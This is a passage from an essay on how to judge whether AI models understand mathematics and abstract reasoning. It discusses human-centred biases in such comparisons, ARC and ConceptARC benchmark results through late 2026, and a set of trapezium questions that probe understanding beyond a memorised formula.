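Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two forms of human-centred bias. The first, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, when something else in the test may have caused the failure. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

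It isn't always clear what should count as a side issue. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. Models did well on these puzzles, but their scores fell when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which those models did badly. This is a fair defence of the models' ability to draw analogies, but it wouldn't help in a mathematics test, where counting is part of the subject.

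The other bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is assuming that a method must be narrow or fake because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf suggest using human abilities as a starting point when looking for similar ones in machines, but not as a condition for having them.

None of this means that a machine should get credit for making the same kinds of mistakes as people. Benny's mistakes were human, and he didn't understand decimals.

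### When an unfamiliar method is a reason for doubt

A difference in method matters when it affects which other problems the solver would get right. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. If a calculator that added only this way estimated the sum as 89, it would answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5, instead of 95.

A pupil who forgets to carry would also answer 85. To catch that pupil, an examiner would set plenty of sums that need carrying. The pupil would get 31 + 58 right, since it needs no carrying, but the calculator could get it wrong if its estimate was poor. An examiner who knows the calculator's method therefore has good reason to set it different questions, such as long sums without carrying. If it gets them all right, the examiner has no reason left to mark it down for using estimates.

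In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked solvers to state the rule as well as apply it in ConceptARC, a set of relatively easy puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside". On one puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a method that should worry an examiner. The intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but the model proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

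On these puzzles, OpenAI's o3 gave the correct grid 77% of the time, against 73% for people on their first attempt. In an evaluation two years earlier, people had scored 91% and GPT-4 25%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). But even the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models received the colours as numbers, whose order could mislead them, while people saw the colours themselves.

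When the models had to work from pictures, none got more than 29% of the grids right, but many of their rules described the right idea. The score therefore understated what the models grasped from pictures, though it had overstated what they grasped in the other format.

### Learning a new rule on the spot

François Chollet introduced ARC in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. Language models did badly on it for several years, which many people took as evidence that they only reuse stored patterns.

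A second, harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid, chooses from a few actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In spring 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best systems scored below 1%. It argued that models' reasoning remained tied to their knowledge of a domain, unlike human reasoning, and that the models were still "bound to task-specific training".

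ARC Prize's *Results* page lists these scores for later models, in per cent:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
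| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

As recently as December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Low scores on these tests are no longer evidence that models in general can't learn a new rule. But many smaller models still do badly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in October, although it scored 94.5% on the original puzzles.

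The scores depend heavily on the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it wrote between turns, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. The first condition is rather like making a person play with no memory except a notepad, so that poor note-taking would look like a failure to learn the game.

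The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not software custom-made for the test. This seems a sensible line, much like letting a pupil bring a pencil to an exam but not a sheet of worked answers to similar questions.

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. The human players came from a group of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. The model also invented a shorthand for its notes, recording objects, rules and planned moves in a kind of algebra. The human players had no scratch pad, so the model had an advantage in this respect.

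The ARC Prize Foundation suspected that developers had trained models on puzzles like those in the first two versions of ARC, partly because Gemini 3 used ARC's usual colour code in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. Developers could generate millions of puzzles and train on the solutions. The model's developers may also have trained it on thousands of similar games, which would make its scores weaker evidence of learning from scratch. But the designers checked that each game differed from the others, and a stored template can't specify in advance the rules of a game the model has never seen. If practice on other games taught the model how to discover such rules, that is a general skill. As Buckner notes, people who seem to learn a new written character from one example have also had years of practice with other characters.

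These games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they resemble school exercises more than research. ARC Prize itself doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence. Success shows that a model can find a rule, but not that it can explain the rule or notice when it no longer applies.

### Six questions about a trapezium

A fair test of mathematical understanding would cover several abilities and set the same questions to people and models. Take a trapezium with parallel sides 7 and 13, height 4 and two slanted sides of length 5. The formula for its area is

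½ × (7 + 13) × 4 = 40

This is because two copies of the trapezium, one turned upside down, fit side by side to make a parallelogram with base 20 and height 4, and the trapezium is half of it. The questions below test whether someone knows more than the formula.

| Ability | Question | Evidence against understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a new case | A slanting cut takes the top off a cylinder of radius 3, leaving a height that runs from 7 to 13. What is its volume? | The solver can do any trapezium but sees no connection |
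| Justification | Why does the formula contain a half? Does the reason still hold if the trapezium leans to one side? | The solver recites the argument but thinks it needs equal slanted sides |
| Finding a planted error | "The area is ½ × (7 + 13) × 5 = 50." Is this right? | The solver accepts it, or objects to the half |
| Knowing when a method fails | Rods of length 7, 5, 13 and 5, in that order, form a frame with hinged corners. What area does it enclose? | The solver answers 40 without noticing that the frame can move |
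| Rebuilding a forgotten formula | Starting only from the area of a rectangle, find a formula for the trapezium | The solver can't proceed without looking the formula up |
| Agreement between explanation and use | What does "height" mean here? In a later session, find the area from a drawing that also gives the slanted sides | The solver defines height correctly, then multiplies by a slanted side |

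Two copies of the cut cylinder also fit together to make a full cylinder of height 20, so the answer to the first question is half of π × 3² × 20, or 90π. Many adults who remember the trapezium formula would miss this. The strongest models would probably get it right, but they could get one problem right because they had seen it before, so a better test would use many new cases of the same idea.

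In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested open models on 1,600 new grid puzzles, each with ten test grids that follow the same rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It would have solved all ten grids for only about 1% of the rules if its successes had been independent, and for 63% if it had either fully grasped or completely missed each rule. No model solved all ten for more than 24% of the rules, so the best of them had evidently learned something general about many rules but applied it unreliably. The researchers didn't test people or the strongest commercial models.

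The follow-up about a leaning trapezium tests justification better than the proof does, because the proof is in many textbooks and could be memorised. Even Newton once gave a bad reason for a correct calculation. Models that won gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad had to write full proofs of unfamiliar statements, so current models can justify results they haven't memorised.

Models seem weaker at finding planted errors, especially those made by people. In the *PotARCin* study, the models had to reject faulty solutions to the 50 new puzzles. They wrongly accepted between 47% and 71% of the errors made by people, and usually a much smaller share of those introduced by a program. A person who misapplies a rule, for example by using the slanted side as the height, produces something that looks reasonable. Beger and colleagues didn't measure how many of these errors other people would have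 caught, and they ran most of the models with little time to reason.

The hinged frame's area changes as it moves, and is 40 only when the rods of length 7 and 13 are parallel. In its other positions the area is smaller. Someone who answers 40 has recognised the numbers and used the formula without checking that it applies, as most of the French pupils did with the captain's age. Models have made similar mistakes. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems could still fail variations on the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The study they cite for this dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

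Skemp would expect relational understanding to help a pupil who has forgotten a formula. A teacher can test this by waiting for the pupil to forget, but a model's weights don't decay over time. Researchers could instead leave the formula out of a small model's training data, or remove the weights that store it, much as Merullo and colleagues did with recited text.

The last question has to come in a separate session, because a solver who has just defined height is unlikely to confuse it with a slanted side. In the *PotARCin* study, each task began a new conversation, so the models couldn't consult programs they had written for other tasks. Models sometimes wrote a program that solved a puzzle's original examples and then got another task about the same rule wrong. On the older puzzles, the program agreed with the model's wrong answer only 21% of the time, so most of these mistakes were lapses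 from a rule the model could state rather than consistent use of a wrong one.

People have such lapses too, like the pupils who know that 6 + 0.32 is more than 6 and still write .38. A teacher would normally show the pupil both answers and ask which one is wrong. The same follow-up would be fair for a model. A model that can use its own definition to find and correct the mistake understands more than a model that defends both answers.
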